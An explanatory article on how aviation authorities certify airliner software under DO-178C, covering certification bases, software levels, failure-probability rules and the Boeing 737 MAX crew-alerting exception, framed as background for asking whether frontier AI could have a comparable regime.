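# Certification authorities and delegated engineers behind DO-178C, and whether frontier AI could have an equivalent

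## The approvals an airliner needs and the place of DO-178C

Engineers who write software for airliners work to DO-178C, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*. RTCA, a private American organisation in which companies and government agencies agree on technical standards for aviation, issued it in December 2011. EUROCAE, its European counterpart, issued the equivalent ED-12C the following month. Neither organisation can compel anyone to use what it publishes, and the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), does not require DO-178C either. The FAA advisory circular that recognises it, *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), describes its use as "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of complying with the rules on software.

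Every airliner maker follows DO-178C, a voluntary text that committees wrote by consensus, mostly because of the approvals an aircraft needs before it can carry passengers. Anyone who wants a comparably strict standard for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, has to know how much of aviation's discipline comes from the document and how much from the authority behind it.

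### Type, production and airworthiness certificates

Section 44711 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code, *Prohibitions and exemption*, bars anyone from operating a civil aircraft in air commerce without a current airworthiness certificate or in violation of the certificate's terms. Each certificate covers one aircraft. For a new airliner, it is the last in a series of approvals that begins with the design.

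The type certificate is the approval of the design. Section 44704 of the U.S. Code requires the head of the FAA to issue one if they find that the product is properly designed and manufactured, performs properly and meets the FAA's regulations. Engines and propellers have their own type certificates. The approved "type design" includes the drawings and specifications, the dimensions, materials and processes, and the limits on how long parts may stay in service. It also includes software, and for all but the least critical programs the source code itself is part of the type design, so a manufacturer needs approval to change the code.

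A type certificate lets its holder seek the other approvals, but does not itself permit anyone to fly. *Order 8110.4C* (2005), the FAA's working manual for type certification, calls it "the foundation for other FAA approvals". The certificate has no fixed expiry date.

A production certificate permits its holder to build copies of the approved design, and only the holder of the type certificate or a licensee may apply for one. The conditions are in Part 21 of the FAA's regulations, *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles* (eCFR). The applicant must name an accountable manager and run a quality system that includes supplier controls, inspections, internal audits and a flight test of each aircraft. A manufacturer may start building under the type certificate alone, but it normally has six months to obtain the production certificate. Until it does, the FAA must inspect each aircraft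 and find that it conforms to the design.

The airworthiness certificate comes last, and the aircraft's registered owner applies for it. The FAA must find that the aircraft conforms to its type certificate and is in condition for safe operation. If the aircraft is new and comes from a factory with a production certificate, the owner is entitled to the airworthiness certificate "without further showing", although the FAA may still inspect the aircraft. The FAA in effect relies on the factory's quality system rather than on its own check of each aircraft. Congress has set a civil penalty of up to $1 million per aircraft for a manufacturer that knowingly presents one that departs from the approved design. The certificate transfers with the aircraft when it is sold, and stays in effect only while the owner maintains and alters the aircraft according to the rules.

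An aircraft can fly without completing the chain of approvals if the FAA issues it an experimental airworthiness certificate. These certificates usually last three years and cover research and the test flights a manufacturer uses to gather its evidence, but an airline cannot run a passenger service on one. A manufacturer can therefore design an airliner and write its software however it likes, and even fly it, but cannot sell it to an airline that intends to use it until the FAA has approved the design. *Governing AI with Existing Authorities* (Corrigan, Daniels and colleagues, 2024) points out that because this approval covers the whole aircraft, the FAA's authority extends to every technology on board.

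### Showing compliance and finding it

Two verbs divide the work of certification. The applicant *shows* that the design meets the rules; the authority *finds* that it does.

Showing compliance is most of the work. Under Part 21, the applicant must show compliance with every applicable requirement, tell the FAA how it has done so, and sign a statement that it has complied. It must also carry out all the inspections and tests needed to determine compliance, and allow the FAA to carry out any of its own. The applicant sets out how it intends to do all this in a certification plan. Since the 2005 order, the FAA has required applicants to share that plan; before that, it only "strongly recommended" doing so.

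A finding is a judgement on that evidence. The FAA examines the type design and, once the tests and inspections are complete, decides whether it meets the requirements. For an aircraft, the FAA must also find that "no feature or characteristic makes it unsafe" for its category, so an applicant could satisfy every written rule and still be refused a certificate.

The provisional type certificate, a temporary approval with operating limits, illustrates the difference between the applicant's showing of compliance and the FAA's finding of compliance. By the FAA's definition, the agency can issue one after the applicant has finished the tests, analyses and computations that show compliance but before the agency has finished its own findings.

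A software developer may produce years' worth of requirements, reviews and test results, but it sends the certification office only a short prescribed set of documents, chiefly a plan at the start and a summary at the end, and keeps the rest available on request. The FAA may choose not to take part in the liaison process that DO-178C provides for, in which case the applicant can treat that process as satisfied once it has produced the prescribed documents. The FAA also authorises engineers inside industry to make many compliance findings on its behalf.

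### Powers over aircraft already approved

The authority's power over a design continues after it issues the certificate, and depends first on information. A type certificate holder must report listed failures and defects to the FAA within 24 hours of determining that they occurred. The list includes engine failures, fires caused by a system failure, and any flight control malfunction that interferes with normal control of the aircraft. If an investigation shows that a defect in design or manufacture makes a product unsafe, the manufacturer must report its findings and proposed action if the FAA requests them, and must send the FAA the data it needs to order a correction.

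That order is usually an airworthiness directive, a binding instruction to inspect, modify or limit the use of every aircraft of a type. An authority issues one when it finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist or develop in other aircraft of the same design. Flying in breach of a directive is illegal, so a directive that requires a repair before the next flight grounds the fleet until it is done. The FAA can also ground a type outright by emergency order, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019.

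After an event on JetBlue flight 1230, an Airbus A320, on 30 October 2025, Airbus (2025) concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft for the EU, traced the weakness to a software update in one of the onboard computers (EASA, 2026). On 28 November Airbus asked operators to install protective software or hardware, and EASA issued an emergency airworthiness directive the same day. Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes* (2025) reported that about 6,000 aircraft needed attention and that operators had to make sure they had serviceable flight control computers before they flew again. Airlines might have put off a request from Airbus, but the directive was legally binding and they had a weekend to comply.

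Under section 44709 of the U.S. Code, the FAA can also reinspect an aircraft or a production certificate holder at any time, and can amend, suspend or revoke any certificate if it decides that safety and the public interest require it. Except in an emergency, the FAA must first give its reasons and hear the holder's answer. The holder can then appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency that is not bound by the FAA's findings of fact, and the appeal normally suspends the order. If the FAA declares an emergency, the order takes effect at once. The holder then has 48 hours to dispute the emergency, and the Board has five days to rule on that dispute. Either way, the Board must decide the appeal within 60 days, and the courts can review its decision.

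### What DO-178C contains

A joint committee of the standards organisations RTCA and EUROCAE (Special Committee 205 and Working Group 71, respectively) wrote DO-178C. *DO-178C Introduction*, from Patmos, a consultancy whose founder sat on the committee, describes the standard's aim as ensuring the safety of in-flight software by "imposing a structured development process". Testing cannot feasibly exercise every state of a large program, so the committee asked for evidence of how people built and checked the software as well as how it behaves.

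The guidance consists of objectives, activities that would meet them, and descriptions of the evidence that they have been met. Before writing the software, a developer must write five plans and three standards, according to the *DO-178C Introduction White Paper* from AFuzion, another consultancy. The most important plan is the Plan for Software Aspects of Certification, which explains to the authority how the project will comply. The others cover development, verification, configuration management (keeping track of every version of every item) and quality assurance. The standards set the project's conventions for requirements, design and code.

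Suppose an autopilot must disconnect when the pilot presses a button on the control column. The system engineers give that requirement to the software team. The team turns it into a high-level software requirement, stating for example how quickly the autopilot must disconnect, and then into low-level requirements detailed enough to code from directly. An auditor must be able to trace the button requirement through each step to the code that implements it, and trace any line of code back to the requirement that justifies it. Testers derive their tests from the requirements, then measure which parts of the code the tests exercised. Code that no test reaches is a sign that a test or requirement is missing, or that the code should not be there. For more critical software, someone other than the author must do many of the checks.

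DO-178C is a method for establishing that a program does what its requirements state and nothing unintended. Those requirements come from outside the software team. The system's designers decide how an autopilot should behave, for example, and they follow separate guidance in doing so.

The software level determines how much of the method applies, and the level depends on the worst outcome that a software failure could cause or contribute to.

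| Software level | Worst effect of a failure |
|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft |
| B | Hazardous: a large loss of safety margin, or serious or fatal injury to a few of those on board |
| C | Major: a significant loss of safety margin or a significant increase in the crew's workload |
| D | Minor: a slight loss of safety margin or a slight increase in workload |
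| E | No effect on safety; the objectives of DO-178C do not apply |

The safety assessment of the aircraft's systems determines the level, so the software team does not choose it. In that assessment, engineers classify what would happen if each function failed. If they underrate a failure, the software will receive less checking, and the team can meet every objective at the assigned level without anyone noticing the mistake.

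The committee also produced companion documents for techniques that had matured since the previous version, DO-178B, was published in 1992. These cover code generated from graphical models, object-oriented programming, and formal methods (mathematical proof that a program has a given property). Another document covers the tools that developers use. The FAA still lets a company use its established DO-178B processes on new projects if, among other conditions, those processes have no known deficiencies and have already produced software at the same level or higher for a certified product.

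### Law, standard and means of compliance

DO-178C is not a law, though people often speak of it as one, partly because the law also uses the word "standards". In the statute, "minimum standards" means the regulations that the FAA issues, and the parts of those regulations that govern aircraft design are titled "airworthiness standards". These regulations are law because the FAA made them under a statute that Congress passed, and an applicant that does not meet them has no right to a certificate.

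DO-178C is an engineering standard, an agreed text on how to do a piece of work well. Congress described this kind of document in a 2013 act on small aircraft, reproduced in a note to the U.S. Code's *Type certificates, production certificates, airworthiness certificates, and design and production organization certificates* (2019). Under the act, a "consensus standard" comes from an organisation that develops voluntary standards openly, by agreed procedures, with a balance of interests and a right of appeal. Such a standard binds nobody by itself, so a maker of office software could adopt DO-178C and drop it at any time.

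A means of compliance is a method that the authority accepts for showing that a rule is met. The FAA accepted DO-178C as one through an advisory circular. The circular is neither mandatory nor a regulation, but an applicant that chooses the method must follow it in all applicable respects.

A manufacturer may reject DO-178C, but it must still show that its software is safe. EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017), the European counterpart of the circular, states that an alternative must meet the relevant requirements and ensure an equivalent level of software safety, and that EASA must approve it product by product. A company that follows DO-178C knows beforehand what kind of evidence the authority will accept, whereas one using its own method would first have to persuade the authority to accept it, with an aircraft programme waiting on the outcome.

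### Three readings of "precondition"

This arrangement might suggest that a single authoritative enforcer was a precondition for a demanding software standard. If so, a field that lacks one, such as frontier AI, is unlikely to get a standard like DO-178C by asking companies to agree on it. "Single" can only mean that one body in each jurisdiction decides whether a design is approved, since the FAA and EASA are separate authorities that recognise equivalent texts. "Precondition" is even less precise and covers three different claims.

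One claim is that the committees would not have met, or would not have finished writing the standard, without an enforcing authority that wanted a way to judge software. The relevant evidence is the history of DO-178 and its revisions, including who asked for them and who took part.

Another is that it was needed for the standard to be *demanding*. Companies that will bear the cost of a standard have a reason to agree on a lenient one, and an authority able to refuse a weak text might make them accept a stricter one than they would choose themselves. But engineers who fear an accident, or who want to hold a careless competitor to their own level, might write a strict standard without that pressure.

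The last is that manufacturers would not have obeyed the standard without an enforcer. The prohibition in section 44711 gives them an obvious motive to obey, since an airliner without approved software earns nothing. But in aviation, manufacturers also face pressure from airlines, insurers and courts alongside the certificate requirement. Separating their influence from the authority's requires looking at industries with strict software standards but no certificate that depends on meeting them.

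## How the certification basis sets what must be shown

To decide whether to refuse a certificate, an authority needs rules to judge the aircraft against. The FAA's design rules for airliners run to hundreds of sections, the agency amends them continually, and nobody who wrote them foresaw every design. Before anyone can show or find compliance, the applicant and the FAA have to settle which rules, and which version of each, apply to the aircraft. The resulting list is the certification basis. DO-178C is a means of complying with some of the rules on that list, chiefly section 25.1309, which covers the safety of aircraft systems, but it is not on the list itself.

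### From the application to the list

The certification basis depends first on the date of the application. Under 14 CFR 21.17, an applicant for a new type certificate must show that the design meets the airworthiness requirements in effect on the day it applied. For an airliner, these are mostly in Part 25. Each section of Part 25 has its own history of numbered amendments, so the basis lists both the section and the amendment. If the FAA tightens a rule a year later, the applicant may keep to the old text or choose to meet the new one. This protects a manufacturer from changing requirements for a limited time, because an application for an airliner lasts five years. A manufacturer that has no certificate by then must apply again or accept a later date for determining the requirements, and meet the newer rules in effect on that date.

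The FAA then adjusts the list to the design. If an aircraft has a novel or unusual feature that the existing rules do not adequately cover, the FAA writes a *special condition*, in effect a new rule for that one design, as it did for the Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries. A special condition must aim for the same level of safety as the ordinary rules. If a design does not literally comply with a rule but has other features that compensate, the FAA can make a *finding of equivalent safety*. An applicant can also petition for an *exemption* from a rule, but must argue that granting it would serve the public interest without harming safety.

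EASA takes nearly the same steps under the EU's own Part 21. The main legal difference is that the FAA's Part 25 is regulation, while EASA adopts its certification specifications itself (CS-25 for airliners), and they bind nobody until the agency includes them in a product's certification basis.

| Situation | FAA | EASA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rules for an airliner | Part 25, as it stood on the application date | CS-25, as it stood on the application date |
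| A novel feature that the rules do not cover | Special condition | Special condition |
| Other features compensate for missing a rule | Finding of equivalent safety | Equivalent safety finding |
| Relief from a rule | Exemption | Deviation |
| Record of the discussion | Issue paper | Certification review item |
| Rules for an altered design | Section 21.101 | Point 21.A.101 |

### Issue papers and the data sheet

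The applicant and the FAA may disagree over any of these adjustments, and the FAA records both positions in an issue paper. Inman, Fischer and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Holland & Knight, describe the main types in *Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification*. The G-1 paper establishes the certification basis, the G-2 covers how the applicant will comply, and the G-3 covers environmental matters. The G-1 takes longest because the applicant and the FAA go back and forth over proposed criteria and the applicant must supply a lot of data.

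The FAA must close every issue paper before it grants the certificate, according to *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (Joint Authorities Technical Review, 2019). The FAA convened the Review, a panel with members from NASA and nine other aviation authorities, after the 737 MAX crashes. The panel described certification as a whole as the result of negotiation between applicant and authority. It also found signs of haste in the MAX's issue papers. The FAA closed one even though Boeing and the FAA had used the same abbreviations in it with different definitions.

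The settled list goes into the type certificate data sheet, a public document that forms part of the certificate. Only the authority can change the list, though a manufacturer can propose changes and must do so when it alters the design significantly. When the FAA amends Part 25, the amendment does not apply to designs it has already approved. To require changes to those designs, it has to write a rule that covers existing aircraft or issue an airworthiness directive.

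### When an altered design keeps older rules

Manufacturers often modify a certified design instead of starting a new one. Section 21.101, known as the changed product rule, determines which rules the modified design must meet. Before the FAA issued it in 2000, a modified design could generally keep the rules of the original certificate unless the agency required newer ones.

The FAA first asks whether the change is so extensive that it calls for a substantially complete investigation of the design. If it does, section 21.19 requires a new type certificate, and the manufacturer starts again with current rules. Otherwise the manufacturer can apply to amend its existing certificate. The default is still the rules in force on the date of that application, but they apply only to what changes and to the areas that the change affects. Even there, the manufacturer may keep an earlier version of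 a rule, no older than the one in its existing basis, if one of these exceptions applies:

- The change is not significant.
- The change does not affect the area in question.
- Meeting the latest version would not contribute materially to safety.
- Meeting the latest version would be impractical.

A change is automatically significant if it alters the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or if it invalidates the assumptions behind the original certification. An applicant who claims that compliance is "impractical" usually argues that its cost is out of proportion to the safety gained. EASA's version is almost identical because the authorities harmonised their rules.

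One argument for this leniency is that manufacturers would have a reason to leave an old design unchanged if every improvement required it to meet all the current rules. But the thresholds are vague. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA had not clearly defined "substantial", "affect" or "material", and that FAA officials disagreed about how to apply the rule. The guidance on when a change is substantial enough to need a new certificate focused on large structural changes and did not count new software, or a new role for the pilots, as substantial.

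### The 737 MAX as an amended 737

The FAA certified the first 737 in December 1967, and the MAX was its twelfth derivative. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020), a report by the committee's Democratic staff, traces the history. Boeing had been planning an entirely new aircraft. In 2011, when American Airlines was about to order hundreds of Airbus A320-family aircraft, including a version with more efficient engines, Boeing decided to put new engines on the 737 instead. An industry analyst estimated that this would cost about $3 billion, compared with around $10 billion for a new design.

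The MAX's new engines were larger, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher on the wing, and lengthened the nose gear by about eight inches. The G-1 issue paper listed 201 changes from the previous model, 94 of them to systems. In July 2012 the FAA found that the MAX was a significant change. That ruled out the first exception, so Boeing had to use one of the others to justify each older rule it wanted to keep.

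By the time the FAA issued the amended certificate in March 2017, the certification basis mixed rules from 1967, from the 2012 application and from the years between, plus a few later ones that Boeing had elected to meet. About 40 regulations carried exceptions. The Joint Authorities Technical Review looked closely at several of the rules:

| Rule | How it applied to the 737 MAX |
|---|---|
| 25.1309, safety of systems | Latest amendment, but the FAA still accepted outdated guidance on how to show compliance |
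| 25.1302, cockpit equipment that crews can use safely | No exception on the data sheet, but Boeing applied it only in part |
| 25.1322, crew alerting | Some paragraphs of the latest amendment, with others left out |
| 25.607, fasteners | An exception on the data sheet |

Section 25.1309 shows that applying the latest amendment to a rule is not enough by itself. A working group recommended changes to the rule and its guidance in 2001, but the FAA did not issue the new rule until August 2024. Boeing could therefore meet the latest amendment with methods from 1988.

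Some of the old rules still applied because the basic arrangement of the 737's electronics had changed little since the 1960s. Each flight control function has its own computers, with only loose links to the others. The panel found that this arrangement had driven many later design decisions, and that some newer safety concepts had been judged impractical to add.

### The crew-alerting exception

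Section 25.1322 governs how the cockpit alerts pilots to a fault. The version in force when Boeing applied required warnings and cautions to reach the pilots through at least two senses, and required the system to prevent inappropriate or unnecessary alerts. Since 1982, newly certified airliners have commonly met such requirements with an engine indicating and crew alerting system (EICAS), or the Airbus equivalent, which displays faults and helps pilots decide which to deal with first. The 737 had no such system, and the FAA agreed to Boeing's request to leave it that way. The paragraphs that the Joint Authorities Technical Review found the MAX to meet include neither the requirement for two senses nor the one on inappropriate or unnecessary alerts.

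The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure obtained an internal Boeing presentation from June 2012 that laid out the company's reasoning. Boeing staff acknowledged that the 737's alerting would not comply with the latest rule, and that a compliant design would resemble the 787's. Full compliance would put the programme's cost and schedule at risk, and airlines with other 737s would have to give their pilots more training. The team planned to argue that compliance was impractical because the cost outweighed the safety gain. It wanted help from Boeing's finance staff on "how to structure our cost story", and support from the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA.

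Boeing emphasised to the FAA that pilots should find a common flight deck across the 737 family. That argument has some safety merit, since a pilot who moves between two versions of an aircraft is less likely to misread an alert that looks the same in both. In February 2014 the FAA noted that it and Boeing might differ about the reasons for some exceptions, but it accepted the case on practicality and cost.

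Critics said the exception had left pilots without help they needed. In 2019 the National Transportation Safety Board warned that several simultaneous alerts make it harder for pilots to identify the right procedure, and some experts told reporters that an EICAS might have reduced the confusion in both crashes. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX wrote to a Senate committee in 2020 that amending the old certificate had let the company avoid modern safety features. A special committee appointed by the US transport secretary took the opposite view of the amended certificate. The experts it interviewed consistently said that a new type certificate would not have brought more rigorous scrutiny or a safer aircraft.

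The special committee may have been right about scrutiny, but a new certificate would also have changed which rules applied. The exceptions in section 21.101 apply only to changes to an approved design. With a new design, Boeing would have had to meet section 25.1322 in full, persuade the FAA that an alternative was equally safe, or petition for an exemption. It is less clear whether that would have prevented the crashes. Better alerts might have helped the pilots understand what was happening, but they would not have stopped the flight control function MCAS from pushing the nose down.

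In the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020, Congress barred the FAA from certifying airliners without a modern crew-alerting system, starting at the end of 2022. When that deadline arrived, Congress exempted designs whose applications predated the act, including the remaining versions of the MAX, and required other safety improvements to the MAX instead.

### Where a negotiated list works and where it fails

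The manufacturer and the certification authority negotiate the certification basis, and this negotiation is part of what makes it enforceable. The basis lists numbered paragraphs, each at a stated amendment. An engineer can test an aircraft against such a paragraph, but not against the word "safe". If the aircraft fails, an official can withhold the certificate without having to predict an accident. The manufacturer knows the list early enough to design to it, so it has little room to complain later that the target was unfair. Outsiders can use the list too. The data sheet gave no exception to the rule on cockpit equipment, so the Joint Authorities Technical Review could point out that Boeing had applied the rule only in part.

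One weakness is that old rules can continue to apply indefinitely. The panel found no criteria for deciding when a design had become too old to support the safety improvements in current rules. Each exception may be reasonable on its own, but the changed product rule did not require anyone to assess their combined effect.

Another problem is that the review covers the change and the areas the change affects, but not unchanged parts that affect the change. The MAX used the same sensors as its predecessor to measure its angle to the oncoming air, so they fell outside the review, even though MCAS relied on them and that reliance appears to have been involved in both crashes. The panel recommended treating the whole aircraft as affected until the applicant shows otherwise, but the FAA has yet to complete that revision.

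Special conditions and issue papers also depend on someone at the authority recognising that a feature is new. Boeing mentioned MCAS only briefly in the G-1 paper, among the software changes. The panel believed that FAA specialists would probably have required a separate issue paper if they had known the details, because MCAS used a control surface in a way not anticipated when the regulations were written. DO-178C could not have filled this gap, because it takes a function's requirements as given.

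### The 2026 bill on issue papers

Neither the aeroplane nor the helicopter rules fit electric air taxis, which take off vertically and then fly on wings. Section 21.17(b) lets the FAA assemble a certification basis for them from parts of other rules and from new criteria, so the company and the agency negotiate much of it through issue papers. EASA instead published one special condition in 2019 for small vertical take-off aircraft as a class. The trade publication AIN reported in *The year in eVTOLs* on 1 December 2026 that no electric air taxi had yet obtained an FAA type certificate.

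The bipartisan Aviation Innovation and Global Competitiveness Act, introduced in February 2026, is meant to speed this up. *House Panel Advances AAM Certification Bill* (Ryan, 2026) describes the House version, which would give the FAA 180 days from enactment to publish a plan for its issue paper process, its use of industry consensus standards and more stable certification policy. Within 270 days, the FAA would have to give non-binding estimates of how long the main steps should take. It would also have to update its guidance on delegation and set criteria for when a matter warrants an issue paper. The bill has no provisions on certifying AI.

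The criteria could be the most important part. Criteria based on what a feature can do to the aircraft could force a discussion of the next feature like MCAS, while criteria based on how the applicant classifies the feature could give the applicant a documented reason to avoid that discussion. Inman and colleagues read the Senate bill as leaving the FAA sole discretion over whether an industry standard can serve as a means of compliance.

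The Senate commerce committee approved an amended version of the bill on 22 July 2026, with three senators recorded against it. The House transportation committee approved its own version on 15 September. According to Newsroom America, the bill appeared on the Senate's floor listing for 7 December.

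## How DO-178C became binding and whether it needed an authority

DO-178C is not part of an airliner's certification basis, yet no airliner maker treats it as optional. Section 25.1309, which is part of that basis, limits how often dangerous failures may occur. Engineers apply those limits to each function of the aircraft and classify what would happen if it failed. That classification determines the software level, which in turn determines which DO-178C objectives the programmers have to meet.

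### The rule on system failures

The FAA set the basic safety criteria in section 25.1309 in 1970. The current text comes from the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a final rule that took effect that September. The section covers nearly every system on board. For example, it governs a stall warning system that the manufacturer relies on to meet another rule, but not how the aircraft itself stalls.

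The more severe a *failure condition* is, the rarer the rule requires it to be. A failure condition is an unwanted state of the aircraft, such as the loss of every airspeed display, whatever faults caused it. A major condition must be "remote", a hazardous one "extremely remote" and a catastrophic one "extremely improbable". The rule also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophic condition.

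The regulation defines these terms in words. An extremely improbable condition, for instance, is one that nobody expects to occur in the operational life of all aircraft of the type. The numbers are in an FAA advisory circular, *System Design and Analysis* (2024). The FAA first attached numbers to the terms in 1982, because designers were giving aircraft more and more functions whose failure could cause a crash, and the agency wanted to keep the chance of a catastrophic accident from rising.

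Suppose a manufacturer sells 1,000 aircraft of one type and each flies 60,000 hours before it retires, for a fleet total of 60 million hours. The last column of the table shows how many times one failure condition would occur across that fleet at the highest frequency the FAA's figures allow.

| Failure condition | Required to be | Highest average probability per flight hour | Occurrences in 60 million hours |
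|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Probable or rarer | 1 in 1,000 | 60,000 |
| Major | Remote | 1 in 100,000 | 600 |
| Hazardous | Extremely remote | 1 in 10 million | 6 |
| Catastrophic | Extremely improbable | 1 in 1 billion | 0.06 |

A catastrophic condition at the limit has about a 6% chance of occurring at least once in the fleet's life. But the limit applies to each condition separately, and a complicated aircraft has many such conditions.

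The FAA treats the figures as guidelines. A calculated probability up to three times the catastrophic limit can still count as "on the order of" one in a billion. But a calculation alone is generally not enough to show that a condition is extremely improbable, because the inputs are too uncertain. The FAA says meeting the figures provides "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" of compliance.

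Under the ban on single failures, engineers must assume that any one component can fail on any flight, however low its calculated failure rate, so critical functions need some kind of backup. But a backup can fail without anyone noticing, and the aircraft may then fly for months with only the main component working. The 2024 rule limits this risk. In the FAA's example, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the backup has already failed, so the main component may fail no more than about once in a million hours, which keeps the combined chance to about one in a billion per hour. If the main component fails ten times as often, the chance of a hidden backup failure must be ten times lower.

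The FAA acknowledged that, before this change, its regulations did not prevent it from certifying an aircraft in which a hidden failure and one more failure could together cause a catastrophe.

### From a failure condition to a software level

The calculation suits components whose failure rates engineers can measure. Software does not wear out, and an error in a program is in every copy. Two computers running the same program may therefore fail at the same moment, so adding the second does not protect against the error. Testing cannot show that failures are rare enough either, because one computer would have to run for about 114,000 years to accumulate a billion hours.

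In its circular, the FAA accepts exhaustive testing for simple devices but recognises that it may be impossible or impractical for complex systems. In 1998, a working group that advised the FAA questioned whether methods meant for conventional systems gave enough coverage of highly integrated, software-based ones.

The FAA relies on *development assurance*, evidence that the developer worked in a disciplined way that prevents or catches errors. The more severe the possible failure, the more rigorous the work must be. The circular refers applicants to separate voluntary standards: ARP4754 for the aircraft and its systems, DO-178 for software and DO-254 for electronic hardware.

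SAE International, an engineering standards organisation, issued ARP4754 in 1996. Like DO-178C, it is not binding by itself. SAE International's *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026), which explains parts of the current edition, warns against treating its contents as regulatory requirements. At the stage ARP4754 covers, engineers define what each system must do, check that the requirements are complete and correct, and verify that the design satisfies them. They must catch any mistaken requirement at this stage, because the software team will take its requirements as given.

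A set of computers that moves an airliner's elevators, the tail surfaces that pitch the nose up and down, shows how the steps fit together:

1. The engineers consider what would happen if the computers drove the elevators fully down and held them there. The pilots could not land the aircraft safely. The FAA's circular treats any condition that prevents continued safe flight and landing as catastrophic unless other guidance defines it differently.
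2. The condition must therefore be no more likely than about one in a billion per flight hour, and no single failure may cause it. The engineers add duplicate computers and monitors, and calculate how often the hardware would fail in the wrong combination.
3. That calculation leaves out errors in the program. If all the computers run the same program, one error could move the elevators on every channel. The safety assessment assigns the program to Level A.
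4. The software team must meet every objective that DO-178C lists for Level A and produce the evidence for each.

A program whose worst failure would only increase the pilots' workload significantly would go to Level C. The difference affects more than the amount of testing:

| | Level A | Level C |
|---|---|---|
| Worst failure condition | Catastrophic | Major |
| Highest probability of that condition per flight hour | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100,000 |
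| Section 25.1309 forbids a single failure from causing it | Yes | No |
| Qualification of a tool that could insert an error into the program | TQL-1, the most demanding | TQL-3 |
| Reuse of software approved at Level 2 of the 1985 version, DO-178A | Not acceptable | Acceptable |

The row on tools concerns software used to make other software. A code generator can put an error into the aircraft, while a testing tool can at worst miss one that is already there. DO-178C therefore has five tool qualification levels (TQLs), which depend on what the tool does and the level of the program. A tool that can only miss errors needs TQL-4 or TQL-5, even on a Level A project.

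Everything after the first step depends on the classification, which often depends on how the pilots respond. A malfunction may be classified as no more than major if they notice and correct it within seconds, but the same malfunction could destroy the aircraft if they misread it. The FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of such a mistake. In its 2024 circular, it instead asks applicants to verify, with the help of pilots and human factors specialists, that the crew would receive an indication, recognise it and act in time. If the crew cannot reasonably be expected to do so, the applicant must change the system. The MCAS software on the 737 MAX had met its requirements. After the aircraft's crashes, Congress told the FAA in 2020 to emphasise the documentation of failure modes and pilot response times.

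### What an alternative would cost

An applicant that chooses DO-178C as its means of compliance also accepts that the authority can change how the software levels apply. If the FAA publishes guidance for a particular regulation that links failures to software levels differently, it takes precedence over the corresponding section of DO-178C.

The FAA's *Alternatives to RTCA/DO-178B for Software in Airborne Systems and Equipment* (2011) sets out the requirements for applicants that would rather use another method. The circular concerns the previous version of the standard, but the FAA still listed it as related guidance when it published the 2017 circular on DO-178C. An alternative may replace all or part of the standard.

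The applicant should obtain the FAA's agreement to the alternative before starting work. The agency may bring in its chief scientists and technical specialists, and it normally records the discussion in an issue paper, although the responsible office can approve a smaller alternative without one. For each objective it wants to replace, the applicant describes the intent and explains how its own method achieves it. It must also document how the method finds errors, how it connects to the aircraft's safety assessment and how later software changes will be handled. If the applicant raises the alternative late in the project, it should supply an analysis of how its work differed from its plan, and the FAA warns that the schedule may slip.

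The applicant has to show that its method provides the same level of assurance as DO-178B, but the circular does not define that level as an error count or a failure rate. A company with excellent evidence that its programmers make fewer mistakes could still have to argue its case objective by objective. The FAA will consider research findings and scientific evidence, but the officials who decide whether the methods are equivalent know DO-178 well and have little knowledge of the new method.

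Even then, the approval may not carry over to other countries. The circular includes a note: "Although we may accept your proposed alternative, other certification authorities may not." An airliner maker sells worldwide, so if only one authority accepted its method, it would have to repeat the argument elsewhere or produce the DO-178C evidence after all. These burdens help explain why airliner makers keep to the standard.

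For some equipment, DO-178 is closer to compulsory. The FAA issues technical standard orders, which set minimum standards for items such as radios and instruments, and some of these orders name a version of DO-178. When the FAA first recognised DO-178C, it recommended the new version even where an order named an older one. A supplier that followed this advice was supposed to request a deviation from the order.

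The FAA's reviewers, many of whom work for the companies that make the aircraft, can question a developer's plans and evidence. If the answers don't satisfy them, the FAA can decline to find that the aircraft complies with section 25.1309, so one inadequate program can hold up the type certificate for the whole aircraft.

### What following the standard establishes

The FAA says that industry and the authorities accepted DO-178B as a process that shows that software performs its intended function and correctly implements its requirements, and that minimises the possibility of errors. None of these claims concerns whether the intended function is safe.

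It is also hard to say how much safer DO-178C makes the software. Airliners with Level A software also have redundant hardware, trained pilots and mandatory maintenance, and they fly under authorities that can order repairs. No comparable fleet uses software from a looser process. A good safety record could mean that DO-178C prevents many fatal errors, or that the rest of the system catches the errors DO-178C lets through.

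The FAA does not treat approval under the standard as proof that software is sound. A company that wants to reuse an approved program must first review its service history. If the program has prompted safety-related reports or airworthiness directives, or has unresolved problems that could affect safety, the company must plan how to correct the problems. It must also correct any faults in the process that produced the program.

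### Four versions in thirty years

Each revision of DO-178 changed its content, and the early ones also changed the levels:

| Version | RTCA's publication date | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178 | January 1982 | Critical, essential, non-essential |
| DO-178A | March 1985 | 1, 2, 3 |
| DO-178B | December 1992 | A to E |
| DO-178C | December 2011 | A to E |

These dates come from the FAA, but RTCA's *DO-178() Software Standards Documents & Training* gives 1981 for the original DO-178. EUROCAE published an equivalent of each version, the first in May 1982.

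The FAA recognised DO-178B in January 1993, about six weeks after RTCA published it. The FAA did not recognise DO-178C until July 2013, nineteen months after publication, and EASA followed in September. EASA had held a three-month consultation on its own acceptance document in 2012 and recorded 122 comments from five national aviation authorities, the FAA, professional organisations and companies.

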